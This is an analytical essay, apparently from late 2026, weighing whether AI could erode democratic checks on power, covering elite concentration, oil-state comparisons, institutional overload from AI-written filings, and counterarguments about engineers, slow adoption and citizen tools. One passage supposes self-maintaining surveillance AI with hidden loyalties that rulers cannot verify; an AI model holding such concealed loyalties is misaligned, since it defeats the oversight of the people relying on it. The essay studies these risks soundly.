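Carvalho expects concentration to begin when governments, anxious about growth and about China, exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then finance and protect them. The companies would buy up suppliers and customers. Firms that had dismissed their staff and rebuilt their operations around AI couldn't easily go back, so the AI companies would raise prices and take most of the gains. Cheap, widely available AI would weaken this part of the argument, and Carvalho thought such AI became more likely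 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong low-cost model in January 2025.

In Carvalho's second mechanism, elites stop needing other people's work, regardless of how many AI companies there are. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries shared wealth and power partly because they feared riots and strikes, and because factories stopped without workers. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a blacksmith and people to grow the food. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then farm the family's land, clean its house and sew its clothes. The family no longer sells anything, hires anyone or buys much, so there are no wages, sales or profits to tax. An elite like this would have no material interest in whether the rest of the population is healthy or educated.

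In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government with so much AI revenue that it can ignore its citizens. Carvalho has the opposite worry, that a government could lose its income tax just as welfare claims soar. It would then have to strike a deal with the AI industry to pay its bills, and would lose control over the companies. Both outcomes are bad for voters, but they call for different defences. Heavy taxes on AI would help against the second while arguably bringing on the first.

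### What oil money has done to governments

The central premise is that governments which don't need their people's taxes stop answering to them. No country has yet run on AI revenue, so oil states are the closest test. The idea goes back to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a state receiving large payments from abroad could spend freely without taxing its citizens, and could therefore buy off or suppress its critics. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* recounts that later writers reversed the old revolutionary slogan to read "no representation without taxation".

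The political scientist Michael Ross took the idea beyond the Middle East in 2001. He followed 113 countries annually from 1971 to 1997 and compared their fuel exports as a share of GDP with their scores on a standard scale of democracy. Countries that relied more on oil tended to score lower, even after he allowed for other differences between them. The study does not settle whether oil makes countries less democratic or only helps existing autocracies last. Later work mostly supports the second explanation. Ross's 2015 review of the field, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable and that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. It also cites a meta-analysis of 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust harmful effect on democracy.

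The best-known challenge is Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They objected that oil countries differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, such as their history and social structure, and that these differences might explain both the oil dependence and the autocracy. They therefore used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with itself over time. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic, or stay undemocratic for longer, as its oil income grows, but they found no such pattern. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that resources had helped or made no difference in 45 and might have done harm in eight.

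Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, and the curse appeared. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, or five times the rate if only the larger producers are counted. They also pointed out that the oil countries' slow progress towards democracy looks respectable unless it is compared with the much faster progress elsewhere.

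They explain the date by a change in who got the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s, governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts, and prices jumped. Rulers then had enough oil money, for the first time, to do without other revenue. This seems the most convincing account of the disagreement, but it is still disputed. Smith and Waldner argue that the curse occurs overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that elsewhere oil may even have helped stabilise some new democracies. Mexico and Indonesia both had plenty of oil and became democratic.

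Oil money also doesn't determine how well a ruler treats people. Drago and Laine cite a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year, between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the infant death rate was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers spend on welfare when they fear for their survival. Omanis fared far better, but they couldn't vote their ruler out. Their situation is roughly the one Hadshar describes, in which a population is well fed but has no leverage, except that a sultan holds power instead of oligarchs.

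### Norway was a democracy first

Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and has an investment fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for every resident. It is also one of the best-governed democracies in the world. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who notes that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press, well before it found oil.

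Norway fits a wider pattern. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014) studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 and estimated the effect of resource dependence separately for autocracies and democracies. Greater dependence made an autocracy less likely to become democratic, and the effect built up over time. It had no appreciable effect on whether a democracy survived. They argue that oil money stops citizens from winning checks on power but comes too late to remove checks they already have. The data contain only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, so they could have missed a modest effect. Ross calls the evidence on democracies mixed.

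However, a study by Ellis Goldberg and colleagues, cited by Smith and Waldner, found that in American states as far back as the late 1920s, oil and coal income went with lower taxes and less competitive elections for governor. The states remained democracies, but incumbents had an easier time. According to Princeton University's summary of a theoretical model, a region with a varied economy and strong institutions can still become dependent on resources after a shock such as a drop in prices, and may then find it hard to recover. Starting like Norway therefore helps a great deal, but it may not protect a country permanently.

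Like Norway, the Western countries that lead in AI had democratic institutions before the new income. If AI were just a very large source of income like oil, the evidence suggests that most of them would keep their elections and that China's government would find it easier to stay as it is. But AI differs from oil in several ways, not all of which make things worse.

The most serious difference is that oil can pay police and other state workers but can't replace them, while AI could do both. Norway's oil never replaced its teachers, soldiers or tax inspectors, and most of the state's revenue still comes from elsewhere, so Norwegians kept nearly all the informal leverage they had before. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives even Saudi Arabia a reason to develop its people's skills, while AI keeps improving.

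An oil state can prosper while its own people are poor because it sells to foreigners, but an AI company needs customers, and in a rich country most of the final customers are the people whose wages are at stake. Drago and Laine answer that the wealthy could trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves. That is possible in principle, but most existing businesses would disappear, and their owners, who are also powerful, would resist.

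Ownership also differs. AI profits currently go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, a period in which Andersen and Ross find no resource curse. A democratic government would come to resemble a rentier state only if it taxed the AI industry very heavily or took it over, which many people would want if jobs disappeared. Even then, it might have less freedom than the ruler of an oil state. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers make binding promises to those who can take their money elsewhere. Unlike an oil field, an AI company can move its profits and some of its operations abroad. A government dependent on AI taxes would therefore still have to bargain, but with the companies rather than the public.

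### How much of the work AI has taken over

All of this assumes that AI replaces most human work. *Why do we need social singularity?*, the 2026 critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted progress in AI as an assumption these scenarios share. Progress has been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent.

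That is a sixteenfold rise in about 13 months, and it makes the premise much harder to dismiss than it was when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The best system still fell short of the professional on most projects. The index also covers only work a freelancer can do at a computer from a written brief, which leaves out nurses, electricians, soldiers and anyone whose job is largely dealing with the same people for years. But it could understate the threat to freelancers, since many clients would accept slightly worse work at a tiny fraction of the price.

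The effect on employment is harder to see. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

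The two organisations point to AI as a possible cause, and firms might well freeze hiring if they had stopped investing in skills they thought machines would soon have. But the timing counts against AI as the main explanation. The decline began in 2023, and as late as October 2025 the best agents failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the index. Higher interest rates and a correction after the pandemic hiring boom could account for much of the early fall. The shortfall is also measured against a trend that might not have continued. AI may well explain more of the gap in 2026 than it did in 2023, but the total isn't enough to determine how much.

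Neither figure measures political leverage. Workers who lost their jobs would lose their leverage only if the state stopped needing them, and the early stages of replacement might instead increase it. Unlike Kuwait, which gets most of its revenue from oil, a government whose office workers are losing their jobs has less income tax, more welfare claims and many angry, educated voters. The leverage would disappear only later, if AI revenue grew large enough to cover the shortfall and the government could collect it.

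### Whether votes, property and law can stand alone

The most direct reply to the argument is that many people already have political power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work and draw heavily on public funds, yet politicians court them. Carvalho concedes that governments can't dismantle the welfare state even where they can't afford it, and asks readers to consider the political consequences of ending Social Security. Pensioners have votes, legal entitlements and often savings, none of which depends on anyone needing their labour.

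Ownership could extend the same protection to everyone else. If households held a large share of AI companies, directly or through a national fund like Norway's, they would have an income that did not depend on an employer or on the goodwill of future governments. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might go on benefiting from growth through shares and redistribution, but object that people would have less and less influence over what the economy was for.

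Proponents of this argument can reasonably reply that pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to be old one day, have parents, and pay taxes the state badly needs. If almost everyone lived like a pensioner, people would have no such allies. They would depend on courts and officials to enforce their legal entitlements and on the legislature not to tax away their shares. Drago and Laine add that countries compete, and a government that spends its AI revenue on a basic income may fall behind one that spends it on more AI, so even a well-meaning government would feel pressure to spend the money on AI.

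The evidence can't settle this, because every democracy on record, including Norway, has needed most of its adults to work. It supports a narrower claim than either side's: no longer needing citizens' taxes has helped autocrats stay in power but has not usually brought down established democracies. Nobody knows what happens when a government also stops needing its citizens' labour and military service.

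The slowness of the process favours the optimists. A coup might succeed within hours, but gradual replacement of workers would leave time for several elections while they still had most of their leverage. Voters could use that leverage to secure shares, tax rules and limits on automated policing. They would have to notice the change in time, which is difficult if incomes are rising and elections look the same as ever. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and to record how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Drago and Laine suggest watching the public accounts. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue. If income tax shrank while that figure approached the 30 per cent that Norway gets from oil, voters would have a fairly clear sign that their government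 was coming to need them less.

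## The case that institutions could be overwhelmed

The argument that government could fail through overload assumes less capable AI than the arguments about coups and lost leverage do. It requires only existing software, which can write plausible documents faster than officials can read them, and not robot soldiers or the replacement of most workers.

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues from the research group EuroSafeAI and several universities, gives the most detailed version of this argument. It describes government as a loop of three stages that stays responsive only while each stage affects the next. In the input stage, citizens tell institutions what they want through votes, petitions, lawsuits, public comments and ordinary contact with officials. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and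 agencies sort and decide on these demands. In the feedback stage, institutions announce and explain their decisions, so that people can challenge them and adjust what they ask for next.

### Where AI enters the loop

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe seven threats, two of which affect what citizens think before they approach the government. People who rely on a few similar AI models may come to frame public problems in the same way, and assistants that remember and flatter their users may harden the opinions those users already hold. Both can happen at once, because people can use the same phrases from AI models to defend opinions they refuse to revise. Another threat, power concentration, is largely the same as the loss of citizens' leverage.

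Overload begins with what the paper calls congested bureaucracy. Writing an appeal or requesting records takes effort, which has kept submissions to a number human staff can read. This balance was fragile even before AI. After the 2020 election, activists sent so many records requests to local offices that Maricopa County, Arizona, had to move staff from running elections to retrieving documents. An AI agent can now write thousands of different, plausible requests at almost no cost, and the law often requires an agency to process every one. Each group does best by submitting more so that its view isn't lost among the others, which slows the process for everyone.

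Checking identities would not entirely solve this. If every comment on a proposed rule came from a real citizen but most were written with AI, officials could no longer safely assume that a long, careful letter came from someone who knows or cares a great deal about the issue. Jackson and Woolley (2025), in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, similarly warn that replacing political communication with AI may erode representation. Better-behaved models would not help much either, since honest, polite submissions can still take up all the time officials have.

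A related threat is the "epistemic flood", in which political content becomes much easier to produce than to check. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden's voice reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters and urged them to save their votes for November. The calls cost very little to make, but tracing them took a multistate investigation. Journalists and election officials can manage one such incident, but they could face hundreds in the same week and be unable to issue corrections before the vote.

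At the feedback stage, the danger is "unauditable authority". When a caseworker ends someone's benefit, that person can appeal, and a court can question the caseworker under oath. If an AI system made the decision, the reasons given may not match the computation that produced it, and the supplier may keep the details secret. While a caseworker handles hundreds of decisions, an AI system can handle millions, far more than any appeals body could review. Congestion makes this worse because an overloaded office has a strong reason to buy such a system.

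### Lawsuits without lawyers

The best measurements so far come from American federal courts, where anyone may sue without a lawyer but drafting a complaint alone used to be difficult. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 per cent of cases, a share that had barely changed in years. Afterwards they brought 16.94 per cent, and the share was rising by about three percentage points a year.

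The total number of cases rose only 2.9 per cent, from an average of 36,697 a quarter before ChatGPT to 37,765 after it. But filings by people without lawyers rose from 4,152 a quarter to 6,423, while filings by lawyers fell slightly. Cases filed without a lawyer may well take more of a court's time, because no lawyer has weeded out the hopeless claims. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Pro Se Litigation Floods Dockets* (2026) reports that judges and legal experts are worried about the length and complexity of AI-written filings as well as their number.

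Cohen-Sasson does not claim to have proved that AI caused the increase, but the timing fits, and so does other research. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million cases and found a similar rise, mostly in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, and none in more complex ones. The text of the complaints is less conclusive. In two large categories where self-representation had grown sharply, Cohen-Sasson found strong signs of AI drafting in 13.9 per cent of the complaints written without a court template, after correcting for false positives. Yet about 35 per cent of all later filings without a lawyer are above the old level. Either the test misses a lot of AI help, which is likely if people used AI mainly for advice, or something else is also leading them to sue.

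AI does not seem to have helped these plaintiffs win. Complaints that showed signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities than the others, but courts dismissed them more often (61.1 per cent against 53.6 per cent). These figures suggest that judges have more to read, with little benefit to plaintiffs. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* takes a more hopeful view of Shah and Levy's data, as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer. Both views could be right. If courts coped before partly because many people with real grievances couldn't afford to sue, some of the new load is work that courts should have been doing all along.

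### Losing the people who know how

Overload comes from outside an institution, but Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI also damages institutions from within, even when it works as intended. The two Boston University law professors define institutions as the shared roles, rules and habits of fields such as law, journalism and higher education. When AI takes over a task, they say, junior staff don't learn to do it and experienced staff have nobody to teach. Automating decisions also removes chances for someone to object, and people who deal mainly with machines get less practice at working with those who disagree with them.

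Accountability suffers too. Hartzog and Silbey borrow the term "ethics sink" from Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson for arrangements where nobody is accountable for a decision. Schmitz and Bryson think good design can prevent this by keeping human responsibility clear and letting staff verify what the system does. Hartzog and Silbey doubt that these safeguards would survive the pressure to save money and work quickly.

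Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions", which goes well beyond their evidence. Paul Horwitz, reviewing the article for the legal journal Jotwell, relays an objection from Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, who asks what AI is being compared with. Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they ought to work, but a tenant who can't afford a lawyer is choosing between flawed AI help and no help. Horwitz suspects that AI is speeding up a decline that began before it. Still, their point about expertise bears on whether a country could recover from overload. A court can clear a backlog once filings fall, but if it has stopped training people who can do the work without AI, replacing them will take years.

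### A conference that doubled in size

One small example is STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, which received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. Its programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. In November 2026, STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions.

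The committee has 99 members, which works out to about 17 papers per member, up from eight at the old volume. If members wrote all the reviews and every paper got three, each member would write about 50 instead of 24. Papers were due on 2 November and decisions are due on 1 February, which leaves 13 weeks, or nearly four reviews a week on top of an academic job. In practice outside reviewers take some of the load, but they are harder to find if every conference is growing. Submissions to SODA and ITCS, two other conferences in the same field, grew by 50 and 66 per cent, and submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

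STOC's new rules limit each author to five papers, require authors' names on submissions and make every submission public. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video counts as withdrawn, and reviewers may reject a paper because the talk is poor. The video requirement restores some of the effort that AI removed, mostly for authors. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, but reviewers need only watch the ones they have doubts about.

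The case is better evidence of overload than of successful adaptation. Submissions exceeded the top of the committee's range even with the rules in place, though nobody knows how many there would have been without them. A limit of five papers per person doesn't stop a thousand new authors from submitting one each. Many of the extra papers may be good, since AI now helps to solve real problems in the field, but good papers take just as long to read. The committee did act quickly, changing its rules within one annual cycle. It called the changes experiments, so it can drop any that fail.

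New limits can also exclude people who do good work. ICLR is restricting submissions from author groups with no member in its reviewer pool. The previous year, it rejected a quarter of such papers without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by committee members. But it also found many excellent papers from such groups.

### Why a court would adapt more slowly

A court can't simply limit everyone to five lawsuits, because someone whose civil-rights claim it wrongly refuses to hear may have nowhere else to go, unlike a researcher whose paper is rejected by a conference. Judges can order people who sue repeatedly to ask permission before filing again. But Cohen-Sasson found that, at least in the cases studied, complaints with signs of AI drafting came disproportionately from people who had not filed before, so such orders would do little to limit them.

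Court and legislative rules are slow to change. Individual judges can issue orders for their own courtrooms, but an amendment to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure usually takes two or three years. It has to go through several committees, the Supreme Court and Congress, and AI could flood the public comment period with machine-written submissions. A legislature needs a majority to change its procedures, and some of its members will represent the people who gain from the existing ones.

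Legislatures can nevertheless move quickly on a narrow problem. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan responded in 2024 to fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. The government put 447 randomly selected citizens into 44 online discussion rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 per cent within a year. Audrey Tang, a co-author of the paper, was Taiwan's digital minister at the time and so is not a neutral source. But random selection has a clear advantage over open comment, because people cannot flood the process with fake participants.

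Delay is risky because backlogs can start suddenly. A court that can decide 100 cases a week keeps up when 95 arrive, but if 105 arrive, its backlog grows by five a week, or 260 a year, until something changes. The court can reverse this if filings fall or it hires more staff, but the measures officials take to cope may be harder to undo. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to add complicated forms, charge for faster handling or stop answering whole classes of request. Those measures fall hardest on people with little money or time, and an agency that has become used to fewer requests may not want to remove them. Overload could then lead to lasting breakdown, in which institutions keep running by responding to fewer people.

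### Who controls the filter

However, AI can read mass submissions as well as write them. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools can make reviewing faster and better. An agency could similarly use AI to group 100,000 comments by argument and summarise them in a few hours. This is a strong answer to the problem of volume, and it makes government less likely to stop functioning entirely than the paper on congested bureaucracy might suggest.

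Filtering public comments gives great influence to whoever sets up the filter. Suppose officials receive 100,000 comments, of which 10,000 come from people with something to say and 90,000 are padding mass-produced by AI. A filter that removes 90 per cent of the padding and wrongly discards 5 per cent of the real comments would leave officials with 18,500 to read, almost half of them still padding, and 500 real comments would be lost. A stricter filter would remove more padding but also more real comments. Somebody has to choose how strict to make it, and most citizens would never know about that choice.

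An official could check the filter by reading a random sample of the comments it rejected. But in a sample of 400, the official would expect to find only two or three that were wrongly rejected. That is enough to show that the filter makes mistakes, but far too few to show whether it makes more of them with, say, people writing in a second language. A proper audit would need a much larger sample, and so more of the staff time the filter was meant to save.

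If the agency lacks the skill to adjust the filter, the AI company's defaults will determine much of what gets through. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this "normative centralization". A developer writes rules about which topics and arguments its model should treat as legitimate, and a government that buys the model gets those rules with it. Even if the model follows them perfectly, the rules could be wrong for a country whose voters would have chosen different ones. Governments can change the instructions, retrain a model or run one whose weights are public, so the danger is greatest for those that lack the staff or computing power.

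The paper's remedies include buying from several suppliers, keeping records that auditors can search, and finding ways for people to prove they are human without revealing who they are. It also proposes stronger safeguards for riskier uses. A court that moved from having AI draft internal memos to having it recommend bail would have to tell defendants about the change, keep a full record, have a person approve each recommendation and offer an appeal. But if the court bought the system because its judges were overloaded, that person may have only a minute or two for each case.

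## The case that institutions will hold

Sceptics have four independent reasons to expect that checks on power will survive AI. Rulers may still need people. Organisations may adopt AI slowly enough for everyone else to adjust. Citizens may gain as much from AI as governments do. A country's existing institutions may determine how AI affects it. None of these reasons addresses all three fears of a coup, lost leverage and overload.

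### A dictator still needs engineers

Dictators need police, censors, analysts and clerks, but can't trust them. A general who wins wars is also well placed to stage a coup, so dictators tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and govern badly as a result. In a 2026 article for *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI seems to free autocrats from this trade-off between loyalty and competence but exposes them to a new danger. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) explains that an autocrat could use AI either to watch subordinates more closely or to replace them.

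China has tried using AI to monitor officials. Its Zero Trust system compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019, local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Replacing officials with AI is still mostly a plan. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

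Rulers need engineers to build, repair and retrain these systems, and can't judge whether the engineers do this honestly. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that began by protecting emperors and later auctioned off the empire. The engineers decide which threats the system flags and what information reaches the ruler. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow, President Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. A future ruler might rely on software that sorts intercepted calls and camera footage, and engineers working with a challenger could delay its alerts by a few hours.

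Russia's treatment of its IT workers suggests that the government knows it needs them. When specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the government deferred their conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Seven months later, it excused them from mobilisation. Gunitsky's explanation is that a regime has to keep all its engineers because it can't tell in advance which few it will need. But many employers give favours to scarce workers, so these measures show that engineers can leave, not that they can bring a ruler down.

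Most autocracies also have to rent their best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre that the Emirates are counting on, so the country's AI will depend partly on American law. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can cut off access to a model. A ruler could avoid some of this dependence by running a model whose weights are public, but that model would be a few months behind the best ones, and the ruler would still need chips and people to run it.

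Finally, a regime that knows who its opponents are still needs people to arrest them. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that these people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran supports this argument only in part, because the regime still needed people to put down protests, but enough of them obeyed. The AI cameras it installed to catch women breaking the dress code prevented neither everyday defiance nor the huge protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

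AI may also make it harder for officials to disobey. Officials can stall or leak partly because politicians can't see everything they do. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that AI is changing this by merging records that used to sit in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. Chinese bureaucrats were able to get Zero Trust rolled back because the state still needed them to run local government. They would have had much less bargaining power if their replacements had been ready. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), an essay on Schneier's own site, Schneier on Security, makes a related point about democracies, that a newly elected leader struggles to redirect a large civil service but could very easily change an AI system's instructions.

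Gunitsky concedes that AI systems need staff only "for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent researcher who expected them to become fully autonomous soon. Suppose a surveillance system that once needed 200 engineers now repairs and retrains itself. No engineer can delay an alert any more. But the ruler, who could never judge the engineers' work, can't judge the system's either. To know whether it is loyal, the ruler might have to rely on the company that trained it, or on checks by a second AI system that would also have to be trusted. The hidden loyalties that worry Davidson and colleagues would matter most here. Self-maintaining AI would therefore end a ruler's dependence on staff, but not on whoever made the system. If rulers also had a reliable way to test an AI system's loyalty, little of Gunitsky and Schneier's argument would remain.

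The stage before AI is fully autonomous might suit a ruler. Each of five engineers has more power than each of 5,000 officials, but a ruler can pay five people extravagantly and have them followed everywhere.

The argument is a good reply to the idea that one person could soon rule entirely alone, but a poor one to the fear of a coup by a small group. Engineers with a secret hold over a government are a small group, and the praetorians who abandoned Nero did so for another emperor. The argument is even less reassuring for citizens who are losing their leverage, because an autocrat who has to please 500 engineers has no new reason to please the other 50 million people in the country.

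### Forty years to rearrange a factory

The second argument is about how long AI will take to change society. Its best-known version is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change nearly everything. New AI methods have to become products, people have to start using the products, and organisations then have to rearrange themselves around them, and there is a limit to how fast each stage can happen.

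Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of slow adoption is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI use also looked shallow in August 2024, when 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

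Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that harm comes from deploying AI rather than developing it, so even an AI system that improved its own design would still face external limits. If they are right, governments have many chances to intervene. A tax office, for example, can't hand its work to AI until it has changed its procedures and probably the law. Officials, unions and legislators can object at each step.

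Narayanan and Kapoor predict that change will be slow, but they do not predict that democracy will be fine. They list concentration of power, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance among the risks that matter more if AI is a normal technology, because people will use it to pursue their own interests. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves out much of what someone plotting to seize power would want.

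Narayanan defended the framework in a July 2026 keynote, which the newsletter AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His team had tested models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes consistently doing the same task correctly and recognising mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, but if it might fail on any of them, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan added that the slowest stage, in which organisations restructure, had not really begun even in software engineering.

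Later events have undercut Narayanan's claim in the keynote that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human invention, which he illustrated with a quip from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. That same month, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind, and he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

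The central claim, however, is about organisations, and mathematics is an unusually easy field for AI to enter because computers can check many proofs and nobody needs a licence to publish one. Khanna and colleagues described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, which is close to the supervisory work that Narayanan expects most people to do. The steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index is a bigger problem for the view that change will be slow, because real freelance projects are much closer than exams to the realistic tests Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. But the index measures what AI can do when given a job, not how many firms have reorganised to use it.

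Some well-informed people still expect full automation to be a long way off. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median estimate. If that is right, Americans will vote in three more presidential elections before then, while the economy still needs at least some human workers. But Erdil also saw about a 20 per cent chance that, before 2029, AI research would accelerate so sharply that AI surpassed every human expert. A government that planned only for the median would be ignoring that possibility.

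Some people don't have to wait for slow adoption, so it is an unreliable check on power. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the Princeton view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a laboratory. The company could use the system itself without waiting for customers to reorganise. Kapoor and Narayanan accept a version of this point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they write that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They are discussing hackers and bioweapons, but a plotter with exclusive access to a powerful model would be in the same position. They propose strengthening defences everywhere and keeping powerful AI widely available, so that no one has such an advantage. That could work against a company with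 a lead of a few months, but not against a president whose army had already bought the robots. A government can also order adoption, as the Emirates have, though they have only announced a two-year deadline, and getting ministries to work this way will take much more.

Slow adoption therefore mainly answers the fear that citizens will gradually lose their leverage, because it gives them years to use their votes while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. It also delays coups that require an automated army. But it makes overload worse, because people take up chatbots much faster than courts change their rules. Narayanan says in the keynote that AI has made lawsuits much easier to file, which he calls great news for the employment of lawyers, but it also means more work for judges.

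### An AI model for every citizen

The third argument is that AI could strengthen the people who hold governments to account. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which ordinary citizens have AI agents that check a politician's claims against the evidence and the politician's past statements. Such checks now take time and expertise. If anyone could run them within seconds, politicians would have more reason to avoid dubious claims.

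Page cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants, in which people who used AI to research political questions became more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The gains were about the same as those from an ordinary internet search. This should reassure anyone who feared that chatbots would leave voters more confused, but it is weak evidence of a shift in power, since voters have had search engines for 25 years. A more promising example is Rosie, a program Brazilian activists built in 2016 to check the expense claims of members of parliament and publish the suspicious ones. It can read all of the thousands of restaurant receipts, which few volunteers would do.

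Schneier (2026), in *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good*, says that AI could help more people run for office, make courts easier to use and let legislators write laws with less help from lobbyists. Schneier says all of this is already happening somewhere, but that how much AI helps will depend mostly on the economic system around it. Feldstein and Joshi (2026), in *The Disruptive Politics of AI*, point to recent cases where technology helped citizens remove leaders. In Hungary, the exposure of corruption and new channels outside state-controlled media contributed to the defeat of a powerful incumbent, and in Nepal and Bangladesh young protesters forced leaders from office. But the protesters used smartphones and social media, so these cases are better evidence that rulers can't monopolise a technology than that AI favours the public.

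Page also describes a bad scenario, in which a modern state could assign every citizen an AI agent to read their messages, follow their conversations with chatbots and perhaps listen to them at home. Near the end of East Germany, the Stasi secret police had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million, or one watcher for every 60 people. The expense limited how closely it could watch everyone, but AI agents could do the work for a fraction of the cost.

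Anastasopoulos and Lian think that a state using AI to scan its population for threats would get far more false alarms than real ones. In their example, a state scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a system that is right 99 per cent of the time. The system catches nearly all ten but flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand is genuine. They conclude that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

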